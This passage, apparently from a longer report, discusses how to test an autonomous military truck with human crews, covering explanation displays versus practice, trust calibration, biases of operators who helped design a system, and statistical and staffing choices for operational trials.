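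A tutorial for the truck could consist of 20 short recordings. In each, the crew watches the truck approach something and predicts what it will do. The recording then continues, and an engineer explains the outcome. One recording might show the truck stopping for a boulder, and the next might show it driving towards a ditch full of snow because the surface looked level. In an hour, the crew would see more failures than it would probably meet in a year of driving, and would learn why each one happened.

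The prediction matters because it gives the crew a chance to be wrong. The students trained by Bahner and colleagues learned much more from missed alarms in their own training than from a warning that the aid could miss things. Watching a recorded failure lies between experiencing a failure and being warned about one, and asking for a prediction may bring it closer to experience. Mueller and colleagues also favour tasks in which people hunt for bugs or odd results, because people work out explanations for themselves as they explore.

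A tutorial has some of the same limits as staged failures and other training. It can include only failures that engineers know about, and the crew still needs to hear how often the truck really fails.

### Wood's case for teaming over explanation

In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Wood doubts that explanations do much for soldiers using a system in combat. Wood accepts that they help engineers design a system and find out why it went wrong, but thinks that training closely with the machine matters far more for the people who deploy it.

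Many autonomous weapons in use today contain little or no AI. A missile that homes in on radar signals needs no explanation, provided the people firing it can predict when it will work. More complex systems may be opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how they reach a decision. But if such a system operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations. Reading them beforehand would not help much, because nobody knows exactly what the system will encounter. A list of everything that might affect its decisions would be too long to use, and a shorter list would leave out something that could matter.

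When a person supervises the system in combat, an explanation has to be short enough to read in seconds, so it will omit subtle factors behind the decision. A fuller one would take too long and might require the soldier to be a computer scientist. Explanations can also mislead. Wood describes an image classifier that explained its answers with heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that count towards an answer. For a picture of a dog, the heat map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the one for "transverse flute".

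Wood takes the military dog handler as a model for working with an opaque machine. Handlers cannot read a dog's mind, but after long training together they can usually predict what it will do and when it might misbehave. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by a pet dog, Buddy, including one for idle curiosity and one for when Buddy knows food is nearby. A written guide would not help a stranger much, because even if it said that Buddy sniffs faster when there is food, the stranger would not know how fast Buddy normally sniffs.

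Wood also worries that explanations could make this familiarity seem unnecessary. Commanders might assume that anyone who can read a system's explanations can supervise it, or that training on one system is enough for another. An army could then treat explainability as a "check box" and deploy a system without anyone who knows it well.

Wood argues that other factors matter more than explainability, citing the USS Vincennes, a US cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Wood attributes the mistake to overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and failures of cooperation between units, and argues that explainable software would not have prevented it. This seems right about explanations of the software's inner workings. But a poor interface is partly a failure to give operators the information they need in a usable form, so the case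 also supports better transparency.

Wood relies on reasoning and analogy rather than experiments. The drone experiment supports the worry that explanations encourage people to agree too readily. However, its participants had almost no practice with the software, so they were much like the poorly prepared users Wood warns about. We do not know how a trained handler would have used the same dashboard.

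### What a handler has never seen

A handler knows a dog from what it has already done. Wood concedes that nobody can train an AI system on every scenario, angle and weather condition, so such systems will sometimes surprise people. Handlers can't experience every situation either. Eventually a machine will encounter one that is new to both it and its handler, and their shared experience will then be a less reliable guide.

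Most crews will not have seen how their truck handles a given rare situation. If an icy bridge comes up on one trip in 500, a crew that has made 50 trips has only about a 10% chance of having met one. Dog handlers face rare situations too, but they can often guess from similar ones. For example, a dog that is afraid of thunder will probably be afraid of artillery. It is harder to guess which situations are similar for software, which may classify ice as road in one light and as water in another. A truck crew may also get new driving software every month, which can change the truck's behaviour more abruptly than a dog's normally changes.

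An explanation can help in a situation that nobody has practised. Suppose the truck stops at the icy bridge and the display shows that the truck has classified the ice as open water. A crew that has never seen the truck on ice can look at the bridge and judge whether the classification is right. This fits the finding from DARPA's programme that explanations are particularly valuable in unusual cases.

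However, the explanation also comes from software, which may not have been checked on ice either. The display could show "open water" when the truck stopped because of glare. A practiced crew is more likely to notice that this explanation looks different from the usual ones, much as Wood notices that Buddy is sniffing faster than normal. In new situations, then, practice and explanations may help more together than either does alone.

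Wood's objections are strongest against messages that an operator has to read in the middle of a fight. They apply less to messages read while a convoy is stopped at a bridge, when there is usually a minute to spare, and to what an operator learns before a mission. Wood is right that no briefing can list everything a system will encounter, but the crew at the foot of the mountain pass needed only one sentence about where the developers had trained the software.

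Kong and colleagues also partly disagree with Wood about what soldiers need. They distinguish pilots and operators of advanced military systems from ordinary users because the former want detailed information about their systems. Both views can be correct if operators study the details before a mission and see only a few words during it.

According to *Through a Glass, Darkly*, commitments to have commanders understand military AI systems are under strain in Ukraine and Gaza, partly because there are no clear guidelines on how much commanders need to understand. Without such guidelines, a programme could meet the commitment by adding an explanation screen, which is the check box Wood fears. A more useful standard would be how well commanders and operators can predict what a system will do in conditions they have not seen.

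### A test that could separate the two effects

Suppose the army wants to know whether to spend money on more practice, an explanation display, or both. It could randomly assign drivers to get practice with the autonomous truck, explanations, both, or neither. All four groups would hear the same briefing on what the truck is for and where its developers trained it, so the experiment would test explanations of single actions.

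The two practice groups make 40 simulated trips over open ground and through forest by day, including several failures. The other two spend the same number of hours in a classroom learning convoy procedures, so that no group does better just because it had more attention from instructors. Every driver then faces conditions that nobody has practised, such as ice, dust and a mountain road at dusk. Using results from separate simulator runs, the testers choose equal numbers of conditions where the software does better than a human driver and where it does worse.

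On some stretches of road, the testers freeze the simulator and ask the driver what the truck will do next. On others, they let the driver choose whether to drive or delegate to the truck. The two tasks are better kept on separate stretches, because asking for a prediction might change the choice, just as asking for a first answer changed people's reliance in the student support experiment. The table shows one possible outcome for the choices, using invented figures.

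| Group | Delegated where the software was better | Delegated where the software was worse | Better choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Practice only | 90% | 80% | 55% |
| Explanations only | 75% | 55% | 60% |
| Both | 90% | 40% | 75% |

In this outcome, practice alone makes drivers delegate much more, but it does so everywhere, so their choices are no better. Explanations improve choices by 5 percentage points among drivers without practice and by 20 points among drivers with it. The interaction is the difference between these improvements, 15 points. This result would mean that practice makes explanations more useful, and that an army would gain little by paying for only one of them.

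If drivers with practice alone did as well on ice as drivers with both practice and explanations, Wood would be right that familiarity is what counts, even in new conditions. If explanations made drivers delegate more where the software was worse, as the drone experiment suggests they might, the army should redesign the display before giving it to anyone. The prediction scores would help explain the drivers' choices by distinguishing those who correctly predict the truck's failures but delegate anyway from those who do not see the failures coming.

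Detecting an interaction takes more people than detecting a simple difference between two groups. Suppose drivers' scores within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points. With 20 drivers in each of the four groups, the experiment would have only about a 60% chance of detecting a 15-point interaction at the usual 5% significance level. With 40 in each group, the chance would be nearly 90%. Few field exercises can supply 160 drivers, so this experiment should be run in a simulator, with a smaller trial on real trucks to check that drivers behave similarly there.

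The testers should also check the explanations before the experiment begins, by changing the inputs named on the display and seeing whether the truck's decision changes. They could then include a few stretches where the explanation is wrong, to find out whether drivers with practice are better at noticing the error. On the last few stretches, the testers could switch the display off. If the drivers who had explanations still make better choices, they have learned something about the truck. If their advantage disappears, they depend on the display, and the army has to make sure it stays accurate in places where nobody has tested it.

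## Can one test both familiarise operators and judge the system?

The drivers who finished such an experiment would know the truck better than almost anyone else in the army. They would make good first crews and instructors, but the army could no longer use them to test how newcomers cope with it.

A driver who helps to design the truck is also a less reliable judge of it. Suppose a sergeant advises the engineers for a year and persuades them to move the takeover switch. If the army later uses the same sergeant to test whether the switch is in the right place, the sergeant will find it easily and have a reason to defend it. The engineers may also have fitted the cab to one sergeant's habits.

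### What a test can do for trust

In its April 2024 guide, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office urges testers to insist that operators have repeated contact with a system so they can calibrate their trust in it. On this view, familiarising operators is part of a tester's job.

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems gives testers a narrower role. It covers ways of measuring operators' trust, but leaves differences between individuals to education, training and leadership. The two positions still overlap, because the guidebook also lists appropriately calibrated trust among the results of testing people and machines as a team. A tester could find out where the truck fails and whether its display makes this clear, while the army's schools and commanders work with the soldier who distrusts every machine.

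Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, argues that developers cannot build trust into a system through design and testing alone. Under Tate's demanding definition, a system is trustworthy if it dependably does its job well and avoids doing anything undesirable when used correctly, and if the people meant to work with it dependably use it correctly. A self-driving car that suddenly needs its driver to act after hours of boredom fails this last condition, however well it drives the rest of the time.

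Tate points out that different people need different things before they can trust a system. A general deciding whether to send the truck into service needs evidence that it is good enough, and a test can supply this. A driver needs to know when to hand over the wheel, which depends not only on testing but also on the interface, training and familiarisation. According to Tate, no existing method lets designers produce appropriate trust in advance, and finding what works will often take a lot of trial and error with users.

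Tate's argument seems right about test reports, but a driver who spends two weeks in the truck during a trial is becoming familiar with it through the test. The argument therefore supports planning that familiarisation deliberately but gives little reason to keep it out of testing. A trial can't do the same for the drivers who stayed at home, because they get only the report.

Tate recommends assurance cases, which are explicit arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a particular use. They help here because the test team has to write down each claim separately. The team needs crews who have had only a five-day course to support the claim that new crews can stop the truck in time after that course. It needs crews with six months' experience to support the claim that crews still watch the road after six months, so it cannot use the same crews for both claims in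 the same week.

### How correcting a system changes people's opinion of it

There is some experimental evidence that taking part in a system's development changes how people judge it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 online workers 90 pictures in which software had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves. All the workers marked the boxes in each picture as right or wrong. About half also corrected the mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones, and the researchers told them that the software would learn from these corrections after every 30 pictures.

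Every participant saw 18 mistakes, but the software's accuracy rose over the session for some, fell for others and stayed the same for the rest. People who corrected the boxes thought the software was less accurate and trusted it less, even when it improved. The effect was small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing a mistake takes effort and makes it easier to remember.

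That experiment could not separate the effect of correcting mistakes from the effect of believing that the software was learning, because the same people did both. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, July 2026) reports three experiments that went further. In all three, the software was right 80% of the time in every round.

| Experiment | People | Task | Effect of richer feedback on trust | Perceived accuracy over time |
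|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 online workers | Finding faces | Not significant | Fell |
| 2 | 144 online workers | Sorting textbook passages | Not significant | Rose |
| 3 | 94 students | Sorting textbook passages | Not significant | Rose |

In the first experiment, the researchers separately varied whether people corrected the boxes and what they heard about the software learning. Believing that it was learning made no detectable difference. People who corrected the boxes took a more negative view of how the software had changed. Honeycutt and colleagues write in their abstract that correcting objective errors lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. In this experiment, neither effect was statistically significant, though the one on accuracy came close. The experiment reused some of the 2020 data, so it is not an independent replication.

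In the other two experiments, software sorted passages into history or computer science and listed the five words that had most influenced each decision. Some people only reviewed its answers. Others corrected them, and some of these also chose better words. Neither correcting answers nor choosing words affected trust or perceived accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues think this is because choosing words is partly a matter of opinion, so people felt they were shaping the software to their own way of thinking. They acknowledge that they did not vary this directly, and that the word lists also gave people something like an explanation.

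Other research suggests kinder judgements. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a study of software that recommends academic papers. People who could adjust its settings found the same recommendations more relevant. They also cite research on human teams, in which people trusted a leader more if the leader considered their input and less if the leader ignored it. The sergeant whose switch the engineers moved may therefore judge the truck too generously, and a corporal whose complaint they ignored may judge it too harshly.

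The participants in the face and text experiments spent 11 to 24 minutes on average with software that never used their feedback. These experiments don't show whether a year of advising engineers would raise or lower a soldier's opinion of a system, or by how much, so a test team cannot correct for the bias by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The team should ask people who had no part in the design whether the system is acceptable. For those who did take part, it should rely more on logs than on ratings, because logs can record outcomes, such as whether a convoy arrived on time, that do not depend on the operator's opinion of the design.

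People also thought the software was becoming more or less accurate over time when its accuracy had not changed, whether or not they corrected it. If crews report every week that the truck is improving, the engineers' changes may not be the reason. The team can check by leaving some crews with the old software, without telling crews which version they have, and comparing their reports.

### Who counts as a typical operator

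An operational test should show how ordinary soldiers manage with the system, but the manufacturer has an interest in a good result. The U.S. Code's *§ 4171* generally bars a contractor that helped to develop, produce or test a system from helping to set the criteria for evaluating it. In major programmes, the Code also generally bars the contractor's employees from helping to conduct the operational test.

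These rules concern contractors, so they would not exclude the sergeant who advised on the switch. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing is stricter about data. Testers must hold back a set of test data that the developers never see, because software that does well on familiar examples can do badly on new ones. The same reasoning applies to crews. If engineers spend a year adjusting the display until eight crews like it, those crews' opinions are a poor guide to whether anyone else can read it.

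Engineers make even worse stand-ins. An engineer who wrote the truck's alarms knows what each one means and which fault usually causes it, much as the test pilots in the 737 MAX evaluations knew what was coming. Hand-picked crews can also mislead. A battalion commander sending two soldiers to a trial that generals will visit may well choose the best driver and the keenest volunteer. Drawing names at random from ordinary transport units would be fairer, as long as the team records who was excused and why.

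Even typical crews may behave differently in a test than they do at work. Tate describes software that helped doctors find cancers in medical images in controlled experiments, but in practice raised costs without improving detection rates. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Crews watched by evaluators may also stay unusually alert. The Department of Defense adds that methods for testing people and machines together assume that people respond fairly predictably, which may not be true under stress. Long trials on ordinary deliveries, with few visible observers and normal working hours, would reduce both problems but probably not remove them.

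The test also needs both new and experienced crews, because they are likely to fail in different ways. New crews may fumble with the controls or misread an alarm, while experienced crews may have stopped checking. Experienced operators also find uses for equipment that its designers never planned, and a crew in its first week is unlikely to find such uses for the truck. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which operators later worked out how to use against moving vehicles.

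Suppose, with invented figures, that new crews complete 60% of their missions and experienced crews 85%. If soldiers change jobs so often that 40% of crews are new at any time, the army should expect crews to complete about 75% of missions overall. A test using only the crews from earlier trials would give an estimate of 85%. The team should also report results for new and experienced crews separately, because the 75% average alone would not show that new crews need help.

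### How 160 decisions can count as 33

Suppose eight crews each make 20 decisions about whether to let the truck drive, and they make the better choice in 112 of the 160 cases, or 70%. If the decisions were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. But one crew has a cautious commander and another has a bold one, so decisions within a crew tend to resemble each other.

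Statisticians measure this resemblance with a within-crew correlation. It is 0 if two decisions by the same crew are no more alike than two by different crews, and 1 if all of a crew's decisions turn out the same way. To find the equivalent number of independent decisions, the team divides the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of decisions per crew and *ρ* is the correlation. With 20 decisions per crew and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, so the 160 decisions provide about as much information as 33 independent ones. The margin of error grows to about 16 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 86%. The margin is about 19 points if the calculation also allows for estimating the differences between crews from only eight crews.

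| Crews | Decisions per crew | Total decisions | Equivalent independent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 160 | 33 |
| 8 | 40 | 320 | 36 |
| 16 | 10 | 160 | 57 |
| 16 | 20 | 320 | 67 |

Doubling the number of decisions by the same eight crews adds little information. Their decisions can never provide more information than 40 independent ones (8 ÷ 0.2), however long they drive. Spreading the original 160 decisions over 16 crews provides much more, although the army has to find and train eight more crews.

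The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and a programme should estimate its own from earlier trials. At 0.05, the original 160 decisions would be equivalent to about 82 independent ones. The same caution applies to many field studies. The four robotic vehicle crews at Fort Carson fired in 28 engagements, which would be equivalent to about 13 independent ones at a correlation of 0.2.

### How familiarity reaches everyone else

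A trial might include eight crews when the army has several hundred. The other crews can learn about the truck from colleagues, documents or instructors, but there is little evidence that any of these methods works well.

Opinions seem to spread between colleagues, as they did with the rescue stories among F-16 pilots and perhaps with the Fort Carson gunners' distrust of autonomous driving. But neither case shows that accurate knowledge of a system's limits spreads in the same way. Tate recalls that when American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 MAX back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the airline's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This may have reassured passengers, but it was irrelevant to regulators deciding whether the aircraft was safe. Similarly, a crew that heard a rumour that crews in another company love their trucks would learn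 nothing about how the trucks perform in forests.

Documents can give more people more detail, but reading about a failure may not prepare someone to notice it. In the life-support experiment, students who were only warned were much less prepared than those who experienced missed alarms in training. The crews who commented on a draft handbook are also the wrong people to judge it, because they can fill in anything it leaves out. A better check is to give it to a crew that has never seen the truck, then ask them what the truck will do in several situations.

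Instructors seem to be the best option, since they can stage failures and answer questions. Crews from the trials can no longer serve as new users, but they could become instructors. This is only a reasonable guess, because none of the studies above compared crews taught by trial veterans with crews taught by anyone else. An army could test it by randomly assigning new crews to a handbook, an evening with a trial crew, or a simulator course run by trial veterans. It could then count how many planted failures each group catches and check whether each group delegates less where the truck does worse.

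Each retelling can also lose detail. If every handover passed on 80% of what a crew had learned about the truck's limits, about half would remain after three. The engineers may also have updated the software by then. Giving instructors the original recordings and logs would at least let each new group learn from the events themselves.

### Separate crews, repeated measurements and fresh crews

A programme can handle the conflict between familiarising operators and judging the system by using different crews for each, by measuring the same crews as they learn, or by keeping some crews away from the system until the final test. These approaches work well together but have different drawbacks.

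| Design | What it can show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate crews for learning and judging | How people manage with a system that others helped to shape | More crews to find and train |
| The same crews measured repeatedly | How practice changes performance and reliance | Long absences from normal duties |
| Fresh crews in the final test | Whether the interface and standard training work for newcomers | Each crew can be fresh only once |

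Measuring the same crews before and after practice is the most efficient way to study learning. A cautious commander is likely to be cautious both times, so comparing a crew with itself removes much of the difference between crews. Under the same assumptions as before, if eight crews each made 20 decisions before practice and 20 afterwards, the change in their success rate would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Comparing eight new crews with eight different experienced crews would give a margin of about 22 points. However, changes in weather or software between measurements can also affect the results, as can having taken the earlier test. Switching routes between crews helps, as does including a comparison group that spends the same period without practice.

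Fresh crews should be new to the truck, but they should get the same course that crews will get in service, taught by ordinary instructors. A week of private coaching from the engineers would make them perform better than later crews, while giving them no training would make the truck look worse than it is.

For example, a full programme might take 360 crew-days, or 720 soldier-days with crews of two. Eight learning crews attend four five-day trials (160 crew-days). Eight fresh crews take a five-day course and a ten-day final test (120 crew-days), and the learning crews join that test as the experienced group (80 crew-days). One combined event with eight crews on the same course and test would take 120 crew-days. If the final test leads the engineers to redesign the takeover alarm, repeating the newcomers' part would take eight more fresh crews and another 120 crew-days.

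Testing takes more than the soldiers' time. The Department of Defense warns that examining trust calibration and handovers of control takes extra time and resources, and that checking the measures themselves requires specialised staff and facilities. Fresh crews also make more mistakes, and the machine can crush someone, so they need safety staff and a remote brake. It is therefore sensible for learning crews to drive first, since they can uncover dangers before fresh crews use the machine.

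Some programmes have too few operators to do all this. Perhaps only eight crews are free, or only a few dozen people in the country are qualified to operate the system. Holding back four of eight crews would leave too few for a useful estimate, with a margin of error of at least 22 points. The better choice is to test all eight crews in stages. The team gives them the standard course and measures them while they are still new. It then lets them practise, shows them the failures, and measures them again. It asks them how the engineers should change the truck only after the second measurement.

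This way, testers can use one event both to judge how newcomers perform and to familiarise the participants. The approach works only if the truck is nearly finished, because a major redesign afterwards would leave the army with eight crews who know the old version and no newcomers to test the next one.
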